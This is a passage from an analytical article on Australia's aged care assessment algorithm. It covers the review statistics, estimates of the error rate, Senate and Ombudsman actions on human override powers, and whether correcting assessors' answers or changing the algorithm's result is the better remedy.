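The department cites the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even a thorough trial of the questions would not show that the algorithm sets the right level when nobody can overrule it.

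Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. That many examples are hard to dismiss as a few unlucky cases. But providers earn more when their clients have more funding, so they have little reason to report a client who received too much.

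Overrides would also depend on how well the assessor knows the client. Assessors conduct about 24% of assessments by phone, where they can't see how the client gets out of a chair or whether there is food in the kitchen. This leaves them with less of the context that is supposed to make their judgement better than the algorithm's.

### What the review figures can show

From November 2025 to early June 2026, the department received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions, according to Liao, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 140.

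The department had finalised 606 of the 989 review requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. A further 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes total 541, so the published breakdown does not account for the other 65 finalised reviews.

Any error rate calculated from these figures depends almost entirely on what the 132 changed decisions are divided by. The last row of the table uses the roughly 250,000 assessments that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said had been completed in the first half of 2026, as Aged Care Insite reported.

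| Changed decisions as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that affirmed or changed the decision | 132 ÷ 224 | 59% |
| All finalised reviews | 132 ÷ 606 | 22% |
| All review requests | 132 ÷ 989 | 13% |
| Assessments in the first half of 2026 | 132 ÷ 250,000 | 0.05% |

None of these figures is the error rate of all assessments. The first is far too high if people mostly ask for a review when something has clearly gone wrong. It is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from 46% to 68% depending on how many of the 65 unexplained reviews changed the decision. The last is far too low if many people with wrong results never ask for a review. They have only 28 days to request one in writing, and some are very ill or don't know that a different answer would have brought more help. The periods also don't match exactly, since the reviews go back to November.

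A more basic difficulty is that a review may not show whether the algorithm's result meets the client's needs. The department's reviewers presumably have to apply the same criteria as the delegates. If Joan asked for a review and all her answers were accurate, the reviewers might affirm her level even though it doesn't account for her bad days. An affirmed decision therefore shows that the department followed its rules, but not that Joan has enough care. A changed decision doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm was at fault, because the assessor may have entered a wrong answer or the client may have sent new evidence. Withdrawn requests are even harder to interpret, because the client may have got a new assessment, given up or died.

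The share of reviews that changed a decision also rose. Officials told the Senate inquiry earlier in the year that 24 of the first 181 finalised reviews, or 13%, had led to a different decision. If the later figures use the same definitions, 108 of the next 425, or 25%, changed the decision. The department may have finished simple cases first, or reviewers may have become more willing to change decisions.

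The Ombudsman's investigation did not test the clinical accuracy of the algorithm's results and gave no figure for how many were wrong, according to EconoTimes. Having experienced clinicians reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the original results would give a better estimate of the error rate.

### Where the reforms stand

Delegates have had 42 days after a decision to request the correction of an error. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that from 29 June 2026, the department also let delegates return a finalised assessment to the assessor before making the decision. The assessor amends the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees both the original and new results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround that saved the department from admitting there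 was a problem.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors change a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. According to Aged Care Insite, the Labor government opposed the bill and later moved to shut down debate in the House of Representatives, where the bill stalled. On 18 August the Senate backed a motion demanding the tool's abolition, but such a motion does not change the law.

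The government had meanwhile made some concessions to its critics. A rapid review of the priority system in June left out human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July, Rae was promising a government mechanism for overseeing the algorithm's decisions. The government later announced an escalation pathway for complex cases. Ageing Australia welcomed planned changes to the law that would support human intervention when a funding or priority result is clearly incorrect.

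It is not yet clear how much power this will give anyone. Liao describes an escalation pathway in which assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the escalation pathway sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and a clearer route of appeal.

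In a report on 26 October 2026, after an investigation that began in April, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. Under one, agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to have them reviewed, and make public the rules and formulas behind them. Under the other, a body would keep watch over how agencies automate decisions and audit the results. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

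The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process, so the restriction remains in force. In late November, a Senate committee's interim report also called for immediate legal changes to allow overrides, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). A separate independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

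### Correcting the answers or changing the result

Correcting the answers is enough only if accurate answers always produce an acceptable result. The table compares the two remedies for different kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Correcting the answers | Changing the result |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor entered a wrong answer | Fixes the result and the record | Fixes the result but leaves the record wrong |
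| The questions miss a relevant fact | Works only if the assessor enters something inaccurate | Works if the assessor records the missing fact |
| The formula gives a factor too little weight | Has no honest way to fix the result | Helps only clients whose assessors notice |

Suppose Joan's daughter helps her shower every morning, and the assessor records that this need is met. The daughter is about to move to Perth. An override would raise Joan's funding, but correcting the answer is the better remedy because it also gives the next assessor an accurate record.

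Joan's bad days are different, because "With some help" fairly describes her average week and no option is more accurate. An assessor who thinks the level is too low can accept it or, if the delegate returns the assessment for amendment, change the answer to "Completely unable". Counsellors in Poland faced the same choice when they recorded homelessness as "too much competition". The new function may make the inaccurate answer more tempting, because assessors can now see the first result before they amend the answers and can work backwards from the level they want.

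If assessors did this often, the department would also lose the evidence it needs to improve the tool. The department says it monitors the algorithm's results to refine it, but in Joan's file it would find a severe limitation followed by a high level of funding, and conclude that the algorithm was working well. An override with a recorded reason would show where the formula had failed, and a few hundred overrides for fluctuating illness would show which question to add.

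This argument supports a limited power to change the result. The bill would let assessors correct only results that are too low, so average funding would tend to rise even if assessors made as many mistakes as the algorithm. Clients who describe their troubles well might also gain more than those who are ashamed of them. The department could reduce both risks by requiring assessors to name the specific fact that the questions missed, and by having a second clinician check a random sample of overrides.

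An escalation route could provide the same power with closer control, but it would need enough staff. If only 1% of 250,000 assessments in half a year were clearly wrong, 2,500 people would need it, about four times the number of internal reviews the department finalised in the seven months to June. With a small central team, people could end up waiting in another queue. If assessors could only recommend a change, someone with motor neurone disease might need a different level of support again by the time the team replied.

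The department could find out how often correcting the answers is enough by having clinicians review a random sample of assessments. The clinicians would first check every answer against the free text and, where possible, with the client. They would then judge whether the level that follows from the corrected answers meets the person's needs. If it nearly always does, the government's remedy is adequate and overrides would mostly add inconsistency. If it often does not, assessors could give those clients the right level only by entering something untrue.
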